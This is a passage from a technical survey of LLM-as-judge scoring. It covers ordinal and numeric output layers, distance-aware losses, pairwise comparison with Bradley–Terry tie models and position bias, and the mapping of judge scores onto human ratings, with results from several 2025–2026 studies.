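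Nobody in this work trained a judge, and a judge may not need the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting wide ranges to 0–9 for training. A rating of 85 out of 100 becomes 7.65, which an expected score over single digits can match. The squared error works with fractional labels, but the term for the probability of the correct score needs a whole number.

### Scalar output layers

The simplest numeric output layer multiplies each number in the model's final internal state *h* by a learned weight and adds the results:

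$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

For a model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers, a numeric output layer adds 4,097 parameters. A probe on a frozen judge does the same arithmetic, but training a numeric output layer usually changes the rest of the model too.

If the labels are ratings, the layer can learn from the squared error (*s* − *y*)². It then predicts the average rating, which can be a fraction and can fall below 1 or above 5. Place value and tokenization no longer matter, but the table above and Song and Bahri's results show that this does not make the layer more accurate. Their networks that wrote numbers as digits could also represent the whole distribution of possible values.

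Most reward models use the same layer but learn from preferences. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance that people prefer A, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Such a layer can rank answers, but its scores don't correspond to ratings such as 4 out of 5 until someone maps them onto that scale.

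Raters often say how strongly they prefer an answer, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways developers have tried to use this. One requires the preferred answer's score to lead by more when the preference is stronger, for instance by 3 points for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Another multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. The last replaces certainty with target probabilities such as 0.95 or 0.75. In each case the developer has to decide by hand how far apart the levels are by picking the numbers.

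### Ordinal layers with learned thresholds

An ordinal layer learns the spacing from the data. It computes a score *s* as before, together with thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … that cut the number line into one segment per level. The probability of a rating of *k* or lower is

$$P(Y \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s).$$

Suppose the thresholds for a 1–5 scale are −2, −1, 0.5 and 3, and an answer has a latent score of 1. The probability of a rating of 4 or lower is σ(2) = 0.88, and that of 3 or lower is σ(−0.5) = 0.38, so the probability of exactly 4 is 0.50. The interval for a rating of 4 is 2.5 wide, compared with 1 for a rating of 2. The graded response model, which separates a judge's severity from the quality of the answers, has the same form.

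Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct level. This loss depends only on that probability, so the order of the ratings comes from the structure of the layer.

Afsharrad and colleagues apply this to graded preferences, with *s* as the difference between two answers' scores. Seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better" need six thresholds, and the band between the middle two means "about equal". They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and the similar RM-Bench. The version with thresholds placed symmetrically around zero had the best average in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its clearest win was on RewardBench with Llama and HelpSteer2, at 0.843 against 0.802 for the best of the three hand-tuned methods. With Mistral on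 the same data, a hand-tuned method scored higher, at 0.800 against 0.779.

The model also predicts how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact level for 29.7 percent and came within one level for 72.5 percent. Thresholds fitted afterwards to the hand-tuned models reached at most 16.1 and 48.7 percent. That 16.1 percent is close to the 14 percent expected from random guessing among seven levels, so the thresholds may have been fitted badly.

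Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise that the model's mistakes were also milder. When it ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the wrong answer 0.50 points higher on average, compared with 3.83 for a model trained on plain preferences. But these points have no fixed unit. Training could otherwise reduce the loss indefinitely by multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same factor, so the ordinal model penalises large thresholds, which keeps its scores small. The fall in errors from 433 to 282 is better evidence because it does not depend on the unit.

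Labels that were all off by one level hardly affected the results, because the thresholds can shift to absorb a consistent bias.

Thresholds can't describe every pattern of ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a joke about a politician that three people rated 0 for offensiveness and three rated 2, while nobody chose 1. A threshold model could match this only by shrinking the segment for 1 to almost nothing, and it would then almost never predict 1 for any other comment. A model with a separate probability for each of the five rating tokens can match the split without this side effect.

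A layer with one output per rating is equally flexible, and it can learn order through its loss. The squared earth mover's distance compares cumulative probabilities:

$$L = \sum_k \big(F_k - G_k\big)^2,$$

where *F*ₖ is the predicted probability of a rating of *k* or lower, and *G*ₖ is the share of labels at *k* or lower. For predictions A, B and C above, the loss is 0.18, 1.08 and 0.50.

*Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to train four such layers on a Qwen3-4B model, with almost 59,000 chatbot replies containing advertising. On held-out replies, the predictions' correlation with the labels was 0.85 for relevance, 0.73 for coherence, 0.55 for advertising effectiveness and 0.82 for intention to click. The labels for intention to click came from simulated people. The study did not include a version trained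 with cross-entropy, so the results show that the loss works, but not that it works better than cross-entropy.

The predictions varied less than the labels, with standard deviations 0.86, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.76 times as large. These ratios are close to the four correlations. The ratio and the correlation should be equal for a layer that predicts the average rating as well as its information allows, so the narrower range does not indicate a fault. However, fewer answers will pass a fixed cut-off such as 4.5 than would pass with human ratings.

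### Data, ties, explanations and new rubrics

A model can give scores as tokens before any training on ratings, because it has already learned what "4" means in a prompt. A new output layer starts with arbitrary weights, so its scores are meaningless until it is trained on rated examples. Zhang and Çöltekin trained a small network on about 3,000 texts to predict hate-speech ratings, while Turner-Smith and colleagues used more than 50,000 replies. None of the studies established the minimum needed. Preference pairs may be easier to collect than ratings, but a scalar output trained only on pairs has no fixed level, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

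Using the expected score or the scalar nearly eliminates ties with any of these methods, but the tiny differences that replace the ties need the usual checks. Only the preference version of the ordinal layer uses the data to learn when two answers should count as equal.

TRACT and REAL are better suited to explaining their scores, since both write their reasoning first. Chiang and colleagues' experiment with squared error alone shows that the loss needs a separate term for this reasoning. A numeric layer outputs only a score, but the model could write its reasoning before the layer computes the score from the model's internal state.

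How well a trained judge handles a new rubric depends mostly on how varied its training data is. Feedback Bench contains only rubrics that were absent from the training set, and TRACT reached a correlation of 0.931 on it. Its correlations on the other three tests were between 0.518 and 0.593, so new rubrics were a smaller problem than answers and ratings from a different source. A numeric layer could in principle handle new rubrics too, because the internal state it takes as input depends on the rubric in the prompt. Turner-Smith and colleagues used four layers, each of which measures one fixed quality. These layers worked on 103 invented products, but measuring a fifth quality would require new labels and a new layer.

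### Is cross-entropy at fault?

A model trained with cross-entropy can still learn the order of the scores, as the opening section explained, although nearly all of this work starts from the complaint that the loss ignores distance. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, cross-entropy training recovers how often raters give each score. The expected score computed from those frequencies has the smallest possible squared error, so a distance-aware loss can't reduce that error further.

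Some distance-aware losses would even make the judge worse in that situation. In the opening section's example, raters give answers a 4 in 60 percent of cases and a 3 or a 5 in 20 percent each. A judge that reports these probabilities has an average Wasserstein loss of 0.64, while one that puts all its probability on 4 has a loss of 0.40. Used alone with one rating per example, this loss therefore trains the judge to be overconfident. The squared error of the expected score constrains only the mean of the judge's distribution. The squared earth mover's distance avoids both problems because its average, like that of cross-entropy, is lowest when the judge reports the true frequencies.

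Distance-aware losses should help mainly when data are limited or the model can't represent the true frequencies, but a small sample is not enough by itself. If ten people rate one answer and a model trained with cross-entropy fits their ratings exactly, it learns the share of each score. The average of that distribution equals the average of the ten ratings, which a model trained with squared error would also learn to predict. The losses lead to different judges when the model has to generalize to unfamiliar answers or can't fit all the ratings it was trained on.

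The TRACT ablation fits this. Replacing cross-entropy with the TRACT loss raised the correlation by only 0.012 on Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data, but by 0.031 to 0.050 on the three less familiar tests. The ablation covers only one model and four tests, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

*Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Su and Liu, 2026) provides a similar comparison for essay scoring. It measures agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors more than small ones. Qwen3-8B, trained to write scores in the usual way, reached 0.646. Further training with cross-entropy over the score tokens alone raised this to 0.685, and a penalty on the distance between the expected and the correct score raised it to 0.697. Part of the first gain may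 come from the extra training, which the baseline did not get.

About two-thirds of the small gain from the distance penalty came from two of the ten traits, style and voice. Markers scored each of these on only one of the benchmark's eight writing tasks, so both traits had relatively little training data.

Zuo and colleagues' loss compares the predicted and correct distributions using similarities between number tokens, with closer numbers counting as more alike. As a control, they shuffled these similarities, so that the token "3" might count as close to "9". The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the first three tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the last two.

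| Task | Cross-entropy | Added loss, shuffled values | Added loss, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.97 | 56.17 | 57.16 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 68.60 | 69.90 | 70.10 |
| Arithmetic | 51.83 | 51.98 | 52.37 |
| Reading clocks | 46.39 | 67.98 | 68.61 |
| Questions about charts | 71.44 | 71.74 | 71.95 |

On four of the five tasks, more than half of the gain remained after the shuffling, and for clocks 97 percent did. The added loss seems to have helped mostly by giving more weight to getting the number right, regardless of the distances. The true values still gave the best results on every task, but usually by less than one point.

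When the labels contain whole distributions of human ratings, the choice of loss matters little. Zhang and Çöltekin trained the same small network to predict the spread of ratings for offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.393, 0.454 and 0.307 with the ordinary earth mover's distance, and 0.372, 0.445 and 0.298 with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ignores order and differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. The gap was largest for offensive language, though one might expect it to be largest for hate speech, the smallest dataset, if limited data were the main reason to prefer a distance-aware loss.

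REAL's improvement of 0.019 from adding the probability of the correct score is another reason to keep cross-entropy. A developer with rated examples can first train with cross-entropy at the score position and read the expected score, then add a distance term only if it improves results on held-out human ratings. Much of the published evidence compares a new loss with the printed scores of a judge trained in the usual way, which are easier to beat than its expected scores.

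## Asking the judge which of two answers is better

Rubrics, expected scores and new training losses are all ways to get a better number from the judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, without scoring either. It doesn't have to decide what a 7 means or apply the same standard to every answer. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 may still detect, when given both answers, that only one contains an error.

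The main drawback is the number of calls. Comparing every pair among *n* answers in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1) calls, which is 12 calls for four answers and 90 for ten, compared with 4 and 10 for pointwise scoring. A knockout tournament needs only *n* − 1 comparisons to find a winner, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. The verdicts also don't measure absolute quality.

Ranking all the answers in one prompt takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o, ranking this way on MT-Bench, ordered 86.8 percent of pairs correctly, about the same as with separate comparisons. However, the order of two answers can depend on which others are in the list. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three answers at a time, then replaced one of the three. This reversed the order of the other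 two in 7.1 percent of cases for the 70B model and 10.5 percent for the 8B model. When the replaced answer came first in the prompt, the figures rose to 13.5 and 17.0 percent.

### From verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts can contradict one another and even form a cycle. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6 percent of samples, and the 8B model did so in 10.8 percent.

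The Bradley–Terry model turns such verdicts into a single ranking. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, use it to place political texts on a scale. Each item *i* has a strength *z*ᵢ, and the probability that it beats item *j* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}.$$

A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. If one answer beats another in 7 of 10 comparisons, with no other data, the estimated difference in strength is ln(7/3), or 0.85. Only differences in strength affect the probability of a verdict. The same is true of scores from reward models trained on preferences, which use the same formula.

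The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If A is 1 point stronger than B, and B is 1 point stronger than C, A should beat B 73 percent of the time and C 88 percent of the time. But estimating all the strengths on one scale requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the answers, and an answer that wins every comparison has no finite estimate without a penalty for extreme strengths. The model also cannot represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time, it gives all three the same strength.

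Plain Bradley–Terry has no place for ties. The statistician Roger Davidson published an extension in 1970 that adds one parameter, ν, for how readily the judge calls a tie:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(z_i+z_j)/2}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j} + \nu\, e^{(z_i+z_j)/2}}.$$

The probabilities that *i* wins and that *j* wins have the same denominator, and the numerator is *e* to the power of the winner's strength. When ν is 0, this is the original model. When ν is 2, equally strong answers tie half of the time, and if the strengths differ by 2 points, the stronger answer wins 53 percent of comparisons, the weaker one wins 7 percent, and 39 percent are ties. The data determine ν along with the strengths, so a judge that almost never calls a tie gets a ν close to 0.

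### Running both orders

Many judges favour the answer in a particular position, so evaluators usually run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. "A" in the first run and "B" in the second then refer to the same answer, so they have to match the letters to the answers before combining the results.

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y. With X first, it gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1. With Y first, it gives X 0.4 and Y 0.6. If we take a verdict from each run, each answer wins once and the result is a tie. If we average the probabilities instead, X wins with 0.65, because the judge preferred X strongly in one order and Y only slightly in the other.

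Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods with Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote its reasoning and then chose between A, B and a tie. Accuracy counts a tie as half right. The squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted preference and the label. Both are on a scale where 1 means one answer is better, 0 means the other is better, and 0.5 means a tie.

| Method | RewardBench accuracy (%) | RewardBench squared error | MT-Bench accuracy (%) | MT-Bench squared error |
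|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a verdict from each run, then combine | 56.7 | 0.240 | 57.5 | 0.192 |
| Combine the probabilities, then take a verdict | 73.1 | 0.265 | 78.1 | 0.222 |
| Compute a graded preference from each run, then average | 73.2 | 0.207 | 78.2 | 0.144 |

Combining the probabilities first raised accuracy by 16 to 21 points. The last row shows that the order of the steps matters only when extracting a single verdict. A graded preference, such as 0.65 for X, records how strongly each run preferred an answer, so averaging at the end doesn't reduce accuracy.

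The squared error rose in the second row because a wrong winner has a squared error of 1, while a tie has only 0.25. Breaking a tie therefore reduces the squared error only if the choice is right more than 75 percent of the time. If contradictory verdicts counted as plain ties, the RewardBench figures imply that about 77 percent of pairs were tied under the first method and about 2 percent under the second. By this rough estimate, the judge was right on about 72 percent of the newly decided pairs, which is enough to raise accuracy but not to lower the squared error.

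The benefit depends on how much the order of the answers affects the judge. When the same Llama model could choose only A or B, combining first raised its RewardBench accuracy from 68.9 to 74.2 percent. For GPT-4o, the gain was 0.2 points with written reasoning and 0.8 points without it.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that two options worked better than three or five. With the combined probabilities, Llama's RewardBench accuracy was 74.2 percent with two options, 73.2 percent with three and 70.0 percent with five. But every RewardBench pair has a better answer, so a tie could get at most half credit. The result is therefore weak evidence against a tie option where some answers are equally good.

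The probabilities of "A" and "B" also poorly predict how often the judge is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 490 pairs. Where the judge gave answer A an average probability of 0.98, A was better only 61 percent of the time. Asking the judge to write down the probability that A was better reduced the average calibration error from 0.27 to 0.12.

### Real differences behind tied scores

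The same work, from March 2026, gives the strongest evidence that answers with tied scores can really differ in quality. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 of the 101 values and gave equal scores to 67 percent of the answer pairs, while 16 percent were tied in the reference labels.

This severely limited the judge's ability to choose the best answer. The work measures that ability by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves. If a random choice has an average quality of 0.70, the best possible choice 0.90 and the judge's choice 0.75, recovery is 25 percent. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 percent. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to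 have good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs directly. The share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery, now for choosing between two answers, rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. These figures include 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, which makes both methods look better than they would on close pairs alone.

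The most informative pairs are the 3,662 that had tied scores but different reference labels. When comparing the answers directly, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs and was right in 78.5 percent. Random guessing would be right half the time, so GPT-5 could often distinguish answers it had scored the same. Its accuracy rose from 66.3 percent where the labels were close to 94.1 percent where they were far apart, as expected if it was responding to quality.

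The gain may be smaller for judges that tie less often. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 gave tied scores to 24.8 percent of pairs and reached a recovery of 69.4 percent from scores alone.

The tie rates suggest that GPT-5 often names a winner even when two answers are equally good, though these results do not show this directly. If the rates cover all 7,000 pairs, about 4,190 pairs had tied scores, and about 520 of those also had equal reference labels. Direct comparison produced about 270 ties, about 80 of them among the 3,662 pairs with different labels. That leaves at most about 190 ties among the 520 pairs with equal labels, so GPT-5 must have named a winner in more than 60 percent of them.

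### Winners among equal answers

Tripathi and colleagues tested judges directly on equal answers. They wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 then rewrote compliant answers in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. The judges had to compare the two versions only on formatting, where they were equal, and could choose a tie.

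| Judge | Tied when compared (%) | Tied when scored separately (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 84.6 |

The correct verdict was always a tie, but the judges named a winner in at least 92.7 percent of comparisons, and they tended to favour the restyled version. The larger models preferred assertive answers most, while the smaller models often preferred wordy ones.

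The high tie rates for separate scores call for some caution. Tripathi and colleagues describe computing probability-weighted scores on a 1–7 scale, but these almost never match exactly, so the ties presumably come from whole-number scores. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would also have tied on all of these pairs.

A second experiment included answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions. With both formats, the judge usually identified the compliant answer when the two answers were similar in style. When the worse answer was more assertive, pairwise comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise scores stayed about as accurate. This is better evidence for pointwise scoring than the tie rates, because a judge that gave every answer the same score could not have identified the better answer.

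In a third experiment, on MT-Bench, a model restyled the answer that each judge had originally rejected. The judges then changed their preference in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and rewriting a weak model's answer in an expert's style can make it clearer. Tripathi and colleagues also did not measure how often the judges changed their preference when shown the same answers again.

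Random variation is a separate problem. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons from June 2026, 13.6 percent of verdicts flipped on average. The prompt allowed ties, but a tie was the most common verdict on none of the 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on three for GPT-4.1-mini. When the same judges scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

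Yagubyan concludes that comparisons exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. Some of the differences were probably real but slight, at least in how the judges scored the answers. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so with 50 scores per answer, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points between two answers' mean scores, and the observed gaps are larger. The experiment has no reference labels, so it can't show whether the preferred answers were better.

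The reported position bias is also uncertain. On 72 percent of the questions, GPT-4o-mini usually chose answer A, but the order of the two answers was random in each run. GPT-4o-mini had written answer A in every pair, so the result could reflect a preference for its own writing.

### Where each format did better

Licht and colleagues compared the formats on three sets of political texts: survey answers that express fear of immigration, campaign advertisements that attack opponents, and statements in which members of the US Congress grandstand. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of these texts, and a Bradley–Terry model converted their verdicts into reference scores. The judges either compared the same pairs in both orders or rated each text from 1 to 9. The table shows Spearman correlations with the reference scores. The ratings are expected scores, and the prompts included five examples.

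| Judge | Fear: compared | Fear: rated | Attacks: compared | Attacks: rated | Grandstanding: compared | Grandstanding: rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Ratings did at least as well as comparisons in every case, even though the reference itself came from comparisons. The survey answers also needed only 334 ratings, whereas judging all 6,489 pairs from the human data in both orders would take almost 13,000 calls.

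This result depended on the expected score. Licht and colleagues found that comparisons beat printed ratings, which clustered on a few numbers. Comparisons also had an advantage in estimating distances between texts. For Qwen2.5 72B, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.16 with comparisons and 0.20 with ratings for fear, and 0.19 with comparisons and 0.29 with ratings for grandstanding. For attacks, ratings were slightly better, with an error of 0.17 compared with 0.19 for comparisons. The comparisons and the reference both went through a Bradley–Terry model, which may have made their distributions more alike.

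*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Its dataset contains answers in 47 language varieties, which people rated from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the quality of a native speaker's writing. Eight judges rated the answers one at a time or in pairs. For five of the judges, the table shows how often a judge's ratings of two answers implied the same result as the human ratings (a win for either answer or a tie).

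| Judge | Rated one at a time (%) | Rated side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7 | 59.2 |
| o3 | 45.1 | 58.7 |

All eight judges improved by 10 to 18 points. Seeing the other answer helped more than three graded examples did. The individual ratings also became more accurate, so the benefit went beyond breaking ties.

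However, the judges gave each answer a rating, with a second answer in view for reference, instead of stating a preference as in the usual pairwise comparison. They could also give equal ratings. Whitehouse and colleagues used printed ratings throughout, so the experiment does not show whether side-by-side rating would beat expected scores computed for each answer separately.

Which method is more accurate also depends on how capable the judge is. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5 percent accuracy with comparisons and 88.0 percent with expected scores. The three smaller judges' best results were higher with expected scores than with comparisons: 79.3 against 74.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 72.1 against 63.9 for Mistral 7B, and 75.2 against 69.7 for Prometheus 2 7B. The researchers suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of the second answer.

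Even a strong judge does not always choose better by comparing answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* includes a small test in which judges compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3 percent with comparisons and 26.2 percent with separate scores on 100 prompts, while GPT-5's was 68.6 and 79.8 percent on 40 prompts. The comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The judges made only six calls per prompt, so each pair appeared in one order and position bias may have lowered the comparison results. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was nearly four times its figure on the main benchmark, which suggests that the small test differed from the benchmark in more than the format. The test is too small and too different to overturn the result on 7,000 pairs, but it shows that a gain on single pairs may not carry over to choosing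 among four answers.

### TrustJudge and contradictory verdicts

TrustJudge, whose pointwise method converts probabilities into finer ratings, also has a comparison method, which Wang, Song and colleagues use to reduce two kinds of contradiction. In the first, the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. In the second, it rates A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but prefers one of A and C to the other.

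The baseline takes a verdict with the two answers in each order and records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds the probabilities from both orders for each outcome (A wins, B wins or a tie) and picks the outcome with the highest total. The table shows the share of groups of four or five answers with at least one contradiction, and how often the verdict matched the reference exactly.

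| Judge | Groups of four: baseline (%) | Groups of four: TrustJudge (%) | Groups of five: baseline (%) | Groups of five: TrustJudge (%) | Exact match: baseline (%) | Exact match: TrustJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 17.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 3.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

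Groups of five have higher rates partly because they contain ten sets of three answers, while groups of four contain only four.

Most of the baseline's contradictions involved ties, and many of those ties came from the rule for conflicting orders. A method that produces fewer ties will therefore have fewer contradictions, even if its verdicts are no better. The second kind of contradiction is also not always a mistake. If B is slightly better than A, and C slightly better than B, a judge may call both pairs ties and still correctly prefer C to A.

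The low rates still show that TrustJudge's verdicts are far from random. If a judge decided every comparison by coin toss, 62.5 percent of groups of four and 88 percent of groups of five would contain a cycle. But consistent verdicts can be wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. The higher exact-match rates are better evidence of an improvement, although the gain for Llama 3.1 70B was only about one point.

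### Whether a difference existed and a tie was possible

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile when one separates pairs with a real difference from pairs without one.

| Evidence | Was one answer better? | Could the judge call a tie? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N study, 3,662 pairs | Yes, by the reference labels | Only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable" | Named a winner in 97.9%, right in 78.5% |
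| Tripathi and colleagues, restyled answers | No, by a formatting check | Yes | Named a winner in 92.7 to 97.6% |
| Yagubyan, 29 repeated comparisons | Unknown | Yes | A tie was the usual verdict on none or three |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | In some pairs | Yes, by giving equal ratings | Matched people in 50 to 59%, against 37 to 45% for separate ratings |

Judges named a winner about as often when the answers were equal as when they differed. This suggests that a judge's picking a winner is almost no evidence that the answers differ, though the comparison is loose because the judges and tasks were not the same.

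Every prompt in the table allowed some form of tie, so forced choice cannot explain this. The judges rarely called ties, but in Gondara and colleagues' experiment, two of three judges did so for more than 95 percent of pairs of identical texts. These judges may take a tie to mean that two answers are the same, rather than equally good.

A named winner is therefore less trustworthy when more pairs are equal. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 78.5 percent of unequal pairs, picks the worse one in 19.4 percent, and names a winner in 95 percent of equal pairs. If 16 percent of pairs are equal, as in the best-of-N study, about 68 percent of the named winners are better than the other answer. If half of the pairs are equal, the share falls to 41 percent.

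Whether false winners do harm depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. In best-of-N selection, picking either of two equally good answers does no harm, so direct comparison is attractive if the judge is strong and tied scores are common. On a leaderboard, random choices between equal answers average out over many prompts, but a consistent preference for assertive answers does not. When Tripathi and colleagues restyled the answers of low-ranked models on MT-Bench, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and much less in one based on scores. Training on such verdicts would probably also teach a model the preferred style.

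Comparisons are usually more accurate than printed scores when the answers really differ and the judge is capable. They are only slightly more accurate than expected scores for GPT-4o, and no more accurate for the smaller judges or for the political texts. A developer who can read token probabilities should therefore try the expected score first, since it needs only one call per answer.

### A test set with equal and unequal pairs

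None of these experiments measured both how often a current judge detects real differences and how often the same judge reports differences that don't exist. Tripathi and colleagues' formatting prompts could be used to measure both, because a program can verify which answers are equal. For each prompt, one can prepare the following pairs of answers.

| Pair | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
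|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | Tie | A preference for one position |
| Both follow all instructions, in similar styles but different words | Tie | Reluctance to call a tie |
| Both follow all instructions, one is more assertive | Tie | A preference for style |
| One breaks an instruction, in the same style | The compliant answer | A missed difference |
| One breaks an instruction and is more assertive | The compliant answer | Style outweighing substance |

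Formatting is only one aspect of quality, so the set should also include pairs of open-ended answers that several people have compared. Pairs that most of them call equal belong with the equal pairs, but pairs on which they split evenly are better left out, because those people each preferred one answer to the other.

The judge should see every pair in both orders, with a tie option, and should also score each answer separately. One can then compare three methods on the same pairs: direct comparison, printed scores and expected scores. Expected scores need a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie, as in tie calibration. Direct comparison can also use a threshold, for example by declaring a tie whenever neither answer's combined probability exceeds 0.7. The thresholds should be chosen on half of the prompts and tested on the other half.

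Results for equal and unequal pairs should stay separate, because a single accuracy figure depends on the proportion of each. We need the shares of unequal pairs that the judge ranked correctly, called ties, and ranked wrongly, and for equal pairs, the tie rate and which answers the judge chose in the rest. With 200 pairs of one kind, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish a judge that picks the more assertive answer half the time from one that picks it 70 percent of the time.

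## Mapping judge scores onto human ratings

A direct comparison shows which of two answers a judge prefers, but not whether people would give the better one a 2 or a 5. To find the rating people would give, a developer can collect human ratings for a sample of answers, known as anchors, and use them to convert the judge's scores. This leaves the judge unchanged and costs far less than retraining it, but the conversion can improve one kind of agreement with people and make another worse.

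### Order, individual scores and spread

Some users need the scores to rank answers as people would. Others need each score to be as close as possible to the human rating. Still others need the distribution of scores to match that of human ratings, for instance to estimate what share of a chatbot's replies people would rate 2 or lower.

Unless the judge is perfect, a mapping can't both predict individual human ratings as accurately as possible and match their spread. Suppose the answers that a judge rates 5 have an average human rating of 4.2. Predicting 4.2 for each of these answers gives the smallest squared error, but people rated some of them 5, and no prediction is that high. Stretching the predictions until they vary as much as the human ratings makes them less accurate.

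The table shows this trade-off for normally distributed scores that have a correlation of *r* with human ratings. Errors are root-mean-square, in units of the human ratings' standard deviation, so predicting the average human rating for every answer gives an error of 1. The best predictions have an error of √(1 − *r*²), and scores with the same mean and spread as the human ratings have one of √(2 − 2*r*).

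| Correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) | Error of the best predictions | Error with the human mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 orders two out of three pairs correctly. But if you rescale its scores to have the same mean and spread as the human ratings, they predict individual ratings no better than a constant does.

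### Quantile matching

Quantile matching aims for the right spread. It sends each judge score to the human score at the same cumulative share:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big),$$

where *F*ⱼ(*j*) is the share of the judge's scores at or below *j*, and the inverse of *F*ₕ gives the lowest human score whose cumulative share is at least that large. Take a generous judge that never gives a 1 or a 2.

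| Score | Judge's share | Judge's cumulative share | Human share | Human cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

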